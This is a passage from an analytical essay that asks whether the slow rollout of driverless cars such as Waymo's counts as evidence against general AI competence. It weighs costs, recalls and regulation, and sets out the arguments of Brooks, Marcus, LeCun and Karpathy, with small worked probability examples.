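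According to Rivers, the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. This is more than double the August 2025 figure, but some of the increase probably comes from different counting methods, since the school-bus recall already covered 3,067 cars in November 2025. Recall counts are easier to compare with each other. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 cars with software from before November 2024. If these counts roughly track the fleet, it grew by about 150% in the following year and by 46% in the year after that.

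The price of the cars explains some of the delay. A car with Waymo's equipment cost an estimated $130,000 to $150,000 in 2021, according to Lenox in *Robotaxis are coming to London, but will they make money?*. *The Robotaxi Race Just Got Serious*, from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, gives industry estimates for Waymo's new model, the Ojai, of about $38,000 before tariffs, plus less than $20,000 for the driving hardware. If these estimates are about right, 10,000 Ojais would cost roughly $800 million less than 10,000 of the older cars. A company that expected to save that much would have good reason to wait, even if its software drove well.

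But the price of the car is a fairly small part of the cost of a ride. Banyan Hill reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 16 a day for each of 4,488 cars. If a car lasts five years, a $140,000 vehicle adds about $5 to the cost of each ride, and a $58,000 one about $2. Waymo must also pay for development, depots, repairs and staff. Hong reports that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, but it has yet to show that a larger fleet would be profitable.

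Limited competence can make a system expensive. Karpathy said that Waymo had few cars because they were "not economical". Some of the expense is for extra sensors, detailed maps and remote staff, which make the cars more reliable. The Ojai has 42% fewer sensors than Waymo's older cars. If it drives as safely, better technology will have removed part of the cost.

Regulation holds back some products. Tesla still needs safety drivers in the Bay Area, and few European countries have adopted the rule that allows Level 3 driving at motorway speeds. California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips is different because it followed what the state's DMV, in a statement quoted by Rivers, called "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo then stopped these trips in other states too, although no ban is known to have required it there.

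Liability probably deters carmakers considering Level 3 more than it deters Waymo, which already bears it and had far fewer claims than human drivers in the study with Swiss Re. A single very large court award could still change that.

It is harder to judge whether regulators demand near-perfect safety. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after entries that injured nobody, which looks strict. But regulators have let the cars keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets despite repeated recalls, so they don't insist on perfection everywhere.

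Asked about Level 5 in a 2025 interview quoted by strangecosmos, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the real challenge was "building confidence" that the technology could manage any situation, rather than its capabilities. He has a point, because a system can be safe long before it has driven enough miles to prove it. However, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes on freeways, which is a more direct reason for doubt.

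The table separates five kinds of gap that people often group together as slow deployment.

| Gap | Example | Do cost, regulation, liability or caution explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems in service | Waymo's fleet of a few thousand cars | Probably to a large extent |
| Places or conditions left out | Freeways; Tesla's small service areas | Partly, but some restrictions followed driving errors |
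| People still help | Remote assistance; Andon Labs' interventions in its shop | Partly, since some requests are only a precaution |
| Too little evidence | Death rates for driverless cars | Only indirectly, by keeping fleets small |
| The system tries and fails | Passed school buses; unfinished chores | Mostly not |

Commercial pressure may lead a company to release software too early, but it doesn't explain why the software makes mistakes. The driving models in the CARLA simulator needed no permits and risked no lawsuits, yet the better ones failed nearly twice as often on altered routes. Agents are easy to copy, but Brooks notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, partly because businesses don't want to change how they work. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that agents lack ability. But Andon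 Labs had already given its agent Luna a budget and the authority to run a shop, so reluctance to adopt AI can't explain why Luna forgot its own attendance policy.

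## Whether gaps in deployment count against general competence

A generally competent system would do many kinds of task well, including unfamiliar ones, without engineers having to rebuild it for each. Several well-known sceptics treat the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence that today's AI lacks this ability, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a long way off. These are separate claims, since AI could lack general competence today and have it in three years.

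### Driving as a lower bound

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks reasoned that an AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive at least as well as a person. A self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence, so he called driving a "lower bound" on general intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and was then running Aurora, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded from this forecast that AGI would take at least that long and perhaps much longer. By contrast, 37% of survey respondents at a 2018 conference on human-level AI had expected AGI within five to ten years.

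This argument is partly right. Anything that can learn whatever a person can learn must be able to learn to drive, so a system that can't learn to drive acceptably, even with a suitable car and plenty of practice, lacks at least one human ability. But this conclusion applies only to the system that somebody has tried to teach. Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows only that Waymo's own software isn't general, and nobody had claimed that it was.

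The date doesn't follow. Let $T_A$ be the year when the first general AI arrives, and $T_S$ the year when engineers would finish a special-purpose driving system without its help. If a general AI would learn to drive quickly, the first AI that can drive anywhere arrives in year

$$T_B = \min(T_S, T_A)$$

This is never later than $T_A$, so the date driving is solved is indeed a lower bound on $T_A$. But a forecast based on car companies' progress is a forecast of $T_S$. If $T_S$ is 2060 and $T_A$ is 2035, the general AI solves driving in 2035, and the car companies' slow progress hasn't delayed its arrival. To get a date for AGI, Brooks also has to assume that nobody will build AGI by another route first, which is the point in dispute.

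Urmson's 30 to 50 years may have been a forecast of how long driverless cars would take to spread, rather than of when they would be capable. A reader pointed Brooks to other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of phasing in. Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5, and that the early services would be much more limited. He was right about the early services, but the first capable car could still exist before a country has replaced its old ones.

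### How Brooks's predictions have fared

Brooks has scored his own dated predictions every January since he made them in 2018. His record is a good reason to distrust companies' timetables. In January 2026 he counted 20 predictions by executives about self-driving cars, mostly made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and none of those had come true. In 2019, when Elon Musk was promising a million Teslas that could drive unsupervised within a year or so, Brooks predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. He was right, and Tesla didn't start counting driverless miles until 2026.

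His predictions about driverless taxis are harder to score. In 2018 he wrote that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city would come no earlier than 2032. He later conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he didn't mark the prediction as wrong, because people help the cars remotely and because Waymo is more selective than a human driver about where it stops. He calls such verdicts "hemming and hawing" and uses them when a company has delivered something that resembles what it promised but isn't the same.

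In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed this standard for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote helpers but still declared the prediction safe, because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo had reached 15 by late October, so it would now have to more than triple that number, and Brooks will probably be right. But if he applied the relaxed standard to the 2032 prediction, his complaint about stopping places would be the only remaining reason to count that prediction as correct.

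A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the named date, so someone who always names late dates will score well even if they can't tell a ten-year problem from a hundred-year one. Brooks's correct predictions are therefore much better evidence that the industry was too optimistic than that his date for AGI is right. He gave the date as 2200 in one survey of experts and had moved it to 2300 by 2019.

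### Unusual cases and learning from examples

In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), Gary Marcus argues that AI fails in the open world because systems that learn from examples do well only when the world resembles those examples, and nobody can list all the odd things that happen on a road. He quotes a 2016 interview in which he imagined a driver meeting a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still see that there are a lot of people and decide to wait, but a car may misinterpret the scene because the crowd doesn't match what it has learned. He expects the same weakness in automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots.

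Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, describes a similar problem in language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be a long tail of rarer ones. A system that had seemed very smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" on those.

After Cruise disclosed in November 2023 how much remote help its cars received, Marcus predicted that within a few years people would probably see the whole self-driving industry as an "epic fail" caused by outliers. He also wrote that Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, wouldn't get us to Level 5, and that if driving was this hard, hopes of AGI soon were "wildly unrealistic".

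Three years later, the "epic fail" forecast looks wrong about Waymo, the leading company. Waymo hasn't shown that it can make a profit, but it sells half a million rides a week, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In August 2026 it opened its Houston service to everyone. Marcus could point to Cruise's closure and to the other failed projects on strangecosmos's list, including those of Uber, Lyft, Argo and Apple. The forecast about Level 5 still stands, since nobody has built such a car.

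Marcus's diagnosis has held up better. Waymo's recalls and the altered routes in the CARLA simulator both show systems that handle the usual version of a situation and fail when it changes. What he seems to have misjudged is how much harm these failures would do. That depends on how often a car meets something unusual, how often it gets it wrong, and how often the mistake hurts somebody. To take invented numbers, suppose a car meets an unusual case every 1,000 miles, mishandles one in ten of them, and injures somebody in one out of every 1,000 mistakes. The result is

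$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

or one injury crash from these cases per 10 million miles. Waymo's human benchmark would predict about 38 injury crashes of all kinds over that distance. Marcus's argument is about the middle number, how often the car gets it wrong. A car that slows down, stops or asks a person for advice can keep the last number low without understanding the situation any better.

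Waymo's success is also consistent with his claim that learning from examples isn't enough, because Waymo doesn't rely on such learning alone. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a car needs several kinds of sensor. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale. He adds that even models with "trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

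Axios points out that this view suits Waymo, whose head start is worth more if rivals can't take a shortcut. But Waymo's researchers held much the same view years ago. Drago Anguelov, then its head of research, said in a 2021 talk quoted by strangecosmos that getting machine learning to work robustly with almost no examples was "still an open research problem", so engineers' own knowledge helped. Tesla's end-to-end taxis test Marcus's claim more directly, but they had covered only 3.11 million driverless miles by October, mostly on slower streets, which is too few to settle it.

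### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy is less pessimistic than Marcus or Brooks. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before, which he called the "march of nines". He recalled that a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 had made him think the technology was very close.

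A single flawless ride is almost no evidence of reliability, because even a car that made mistakes on 95% of its rides would have a 5% chance of completing one without any. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999%, which is four more nines, would take about 7 to 10 years.

This is a rule of thumb, and Karpathy didn't specify whether he was counting trips, miles or manoeuvres. It may be optimistic. If errors fell in inverse proportion to the amount of training data, each nine would need ten times as much data as the last, and the work per nine would stay constant only if data became ten times easier to collect and use each time. But a better method could gain several nines at once.

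How far the idea applies to other kinds of AI depends on how much harm their mistakes do. Karpathy thinks serious software is like driving in this respect. Patel contrasted this with the common view that driverless cars took so long to develop because crashes do so much harm. On that view, a coding agent doesn't need to be as reliable as a human driver, who makes a mistake every 400,000 miles. Patel estimated that this meant one mistake every seven years, though most people would take decades to drive that far. But he noted that agents write code constantly, so they would do seven years' worth of work and make the expected mistake much sooner than a person would.

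An agent can be very useful without the later nines of reliability if its errors do little harm or a reliable test catches them. The march of nines predicts slow progress mainly for products whose mistakes do serious harm and are hard to catch. It doesn't show that a system with only two nines (99% reliability) lacks general ability, because people in many jobs make mistakes on more than one task in a hundred.

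Patel also suggested that driving had been slow because its developers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas today's large models already have them. Applying such a model to a new field might then be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted how much of the needed ability these models supply without further work. Results from household robots support his doubt. The robots build on models that have already learned from web images and text, yet the best reported result in unfamiliar homes is only 56% of chores completed. Karpathy agreed that software should spread much faster than cars, because copying a program costs far less than building a vehicle.

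### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) contrasts a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with driving systems that need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials. Gairola (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* that LeCun was still making the comparison in February 2026 and concluded that AI is "missing something big".

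The usual reply is that the teenager doesn't start from nothing. LeCun himself says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, that comes to about $10^{15}$ bytes, 50 times his figure for the text used to train a language model. If the child is then awake for 15 hours a day, they will have been awake for about 87,000 hours by the age of 17.

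At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles took about 18 million hours. That is 900,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice, but about 200 times the teenager's waking life, so prior experience accounts for most of the apparent gap. The comparison is crude because Waymo also uses simulation and test drives, and because its cars already had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million rider-only miles.

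New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, whereas Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver. But a teenager with twenty hours of practice in Phoenix can drive in many more places than a Waymo car can, including roads in other states that nobody has mapped for them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of the argument that allows for prior experience. He says no known learning algorithm would produce a human-level driver from 30 hours of driving practice, even if the AI had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

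The person Byrnes was debating, who had described learning to drive as "fine-tuning" after two decades of "pretraining", wasn't convinced, partly because the resulting model might be too big for a car's computer. They gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human, using over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware and about two years of varied driving. This is one person's guess, and that person conceded a good deal to Byrnes. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes allowed, and they also agreed that a few ideas about learning are still missing.

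A system that learns slowly can still become competent, since a company can train one model and copy it to every car. Slow learning matters more when the system meets something new. A learner driver who drives off while a police officer is hidden behind a lorry needs to be told only once that the officer's order still applies. Waymo took four months to begin installing its fix for that mistake. Nobody can train a system in advance for everything it will meet in an open environment, so the ability to learn from one example is a large part of what general competence would mean there.

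### Whether driving software is a fair test of AI

One objection to all these arguments is that a car's software is a poor sample of what AI can do. It has to fit on a computer in the car and react within a fraction of a second. Patel guessed that driving models have tens of millions of parameters, though he admitted he had no idea of the real figure. The largest language models have many thousands of times more. At 25 mph, a car would travel 56 metres while a model thought for five seconds. A driving system's mistakes may therefore result from its small size and the lack of time, and a larger model might not make them.

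This explains split-second errors well, but not slow ones. In November 2025 a Waymo car tried to squeeze past a delivery lorry outside Brooks's house, on a narrow street in San Francisco. The driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out beyond the lorry. Brooks, who thought the car hadn't seen the driver, walked towards it until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning around, and he suspects a remote helper told it to. He thinks any human driver would have realised the lorry was going to leave uphill, and would have taken another route. The car had well over a minute to work this out, so reaction time wasn't the problem. Its onboard model may still have been too small, but Waymo could in principle send such questions to a much larger model elsewhere, as it already sends them to people.

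A standard of general competence that allowed no failures would exclude humans too. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an article that puts US road deaths at more than 39,000 in a year, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. LeCun even denies that human intelligence is general, on the grounds that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

The kind of failure matters as well as the number. A driver who runs a red light while reading a text message still knows what a red light means. More attention wouldn't help a car that enters a closed lane because its software doesn't recognise the closure. Crash rates can't separate a lapse of attention from a lack of understanding, so to judge general competence, researchers need to know whether a system can handle the situation when it has enough time and is looking in the right place.

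According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun told a 2026 summit in Paris that the absence of Level 5 cars and domestic robots was proof of what AI still can't do. Their absence counts against claims of AGI if the term means an AI with all human abilities. But many definitions cover only non-physical work, and "Levels of AGI" doesn't require physical tasks.

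A definition of general competence limited to cognitive work can reasonably exclude a robot's clumsy grip, but it still covers the hard parts of driving. Turning a steering wheel is easy for a machine. The hard parts are cognitive tasks, such as noticing what matters, predicting what people will do and working out what a police officer wants. It is therefore harder to discount the failure of a model that was shown a video of police holding back traffic and recommended overtaking them.

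### What success at driving would show

Some people instead take driverless cars as evidence that AGI is near. strangecosmos often sees them argue that if deep learning can solve driving, it can solve everything else. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) encourages this view by calling driving "the ultimate challenge for AI in the physical world".

But a system can drive very well and do nothing else. LeCun credits automatic emergency braking, which uses neural networks to recognise obstacles, with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions in Europe, yet a braking system isn't generally competent. Waymo's taxis do far more, but they too depend on sensors, maps and safeguards built for roads, which wouldn't help them run a shop. Brooks's argument also implies that driving well doesn't establish general competence, because reaching a lower bound doesn't show how much further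 there is to go.

Still, the evidence can't count in only one direction. If the failure to solve driving makes AGI soon less likely, then success must make it at least slightly more likely. How much depends on how strongly one expects driving to be solved when AGI is near. Suppose somebody starts with a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. They think driving would still be unsolved today with a probability of 40% if AGI were that close, and 60% if it weren't. On learning that it is unsolved, they should lower their estimate to

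$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 14\%$$

If they had learned instead that driving was solved, they should have raised it to about 27%. Neither change is dramatic.

strangecosmos sees "no plausible reason" for driving to remain unsolved if AGI is imminent. If we replace the 40% with 5% to represent this view, the estimate falls from 20% to about 2%. The same fact about cars can therefore be weak evidence for one person and nearly decisive for another. The 5% is hard to defend, given the small onboard computers, the high cost of mistakes and the possibility that AGI will come from research on language and software. But 40% would be too high for somebody who thinks that the same learning methods have to work in both fields.

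### Where the sides part

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, which more data won't settle. Brooks and Marcus want "driverless" to mean that nobody helps. A reader of strangecosmos replied that Level 5 is the wrong goal, and that a safe and profitable taxi service would be a success even if it relied on remote staff and covered a limited area. That is a sensible standard for transport, but a company could meet it without an AI that can handle unfamiliar situations alone. People also disagree about whether AGI must include physical skills, and the cars' performance won't settle that either.

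A more substantial disagreement is over whether more data and larger models will keep reducing failures in unusual situations. Marcus and LeCun think AI needs a different way of learning. The robot experiments give some support to the other side, since π0.5 improved as its training covered more homes. A better test would be to repeat the comparison of familiar and altered driving routes on each new generation of models, with new alterations every time. If the difference in success rates kept shrinking, learning from examples would be going further than Marcus expects. If models improved on the familiar routes but kept failing on a similar share of the new alterations, the results would strongly support his view.

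The sides also disagree about whether the largest general models would make the same mistakes as driving software. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. Waymo has records of the questions its cars have sent to remote staff, such as whether a school bus had its signals on, and video of the closed lanes its cars entered. Researchers could show these to the largest models, give them as much time as they need, and compare their answers with those of ordinary drivers. If the models did as well as the drivers, the cars' mistakes would be better evidence about the limits of onboard computers than about AI in general. Sceptics could fairly cite driving as evidence about AI as a whole if the models made the same mistakes as the cars, such as judging that a coned-off lane was open.
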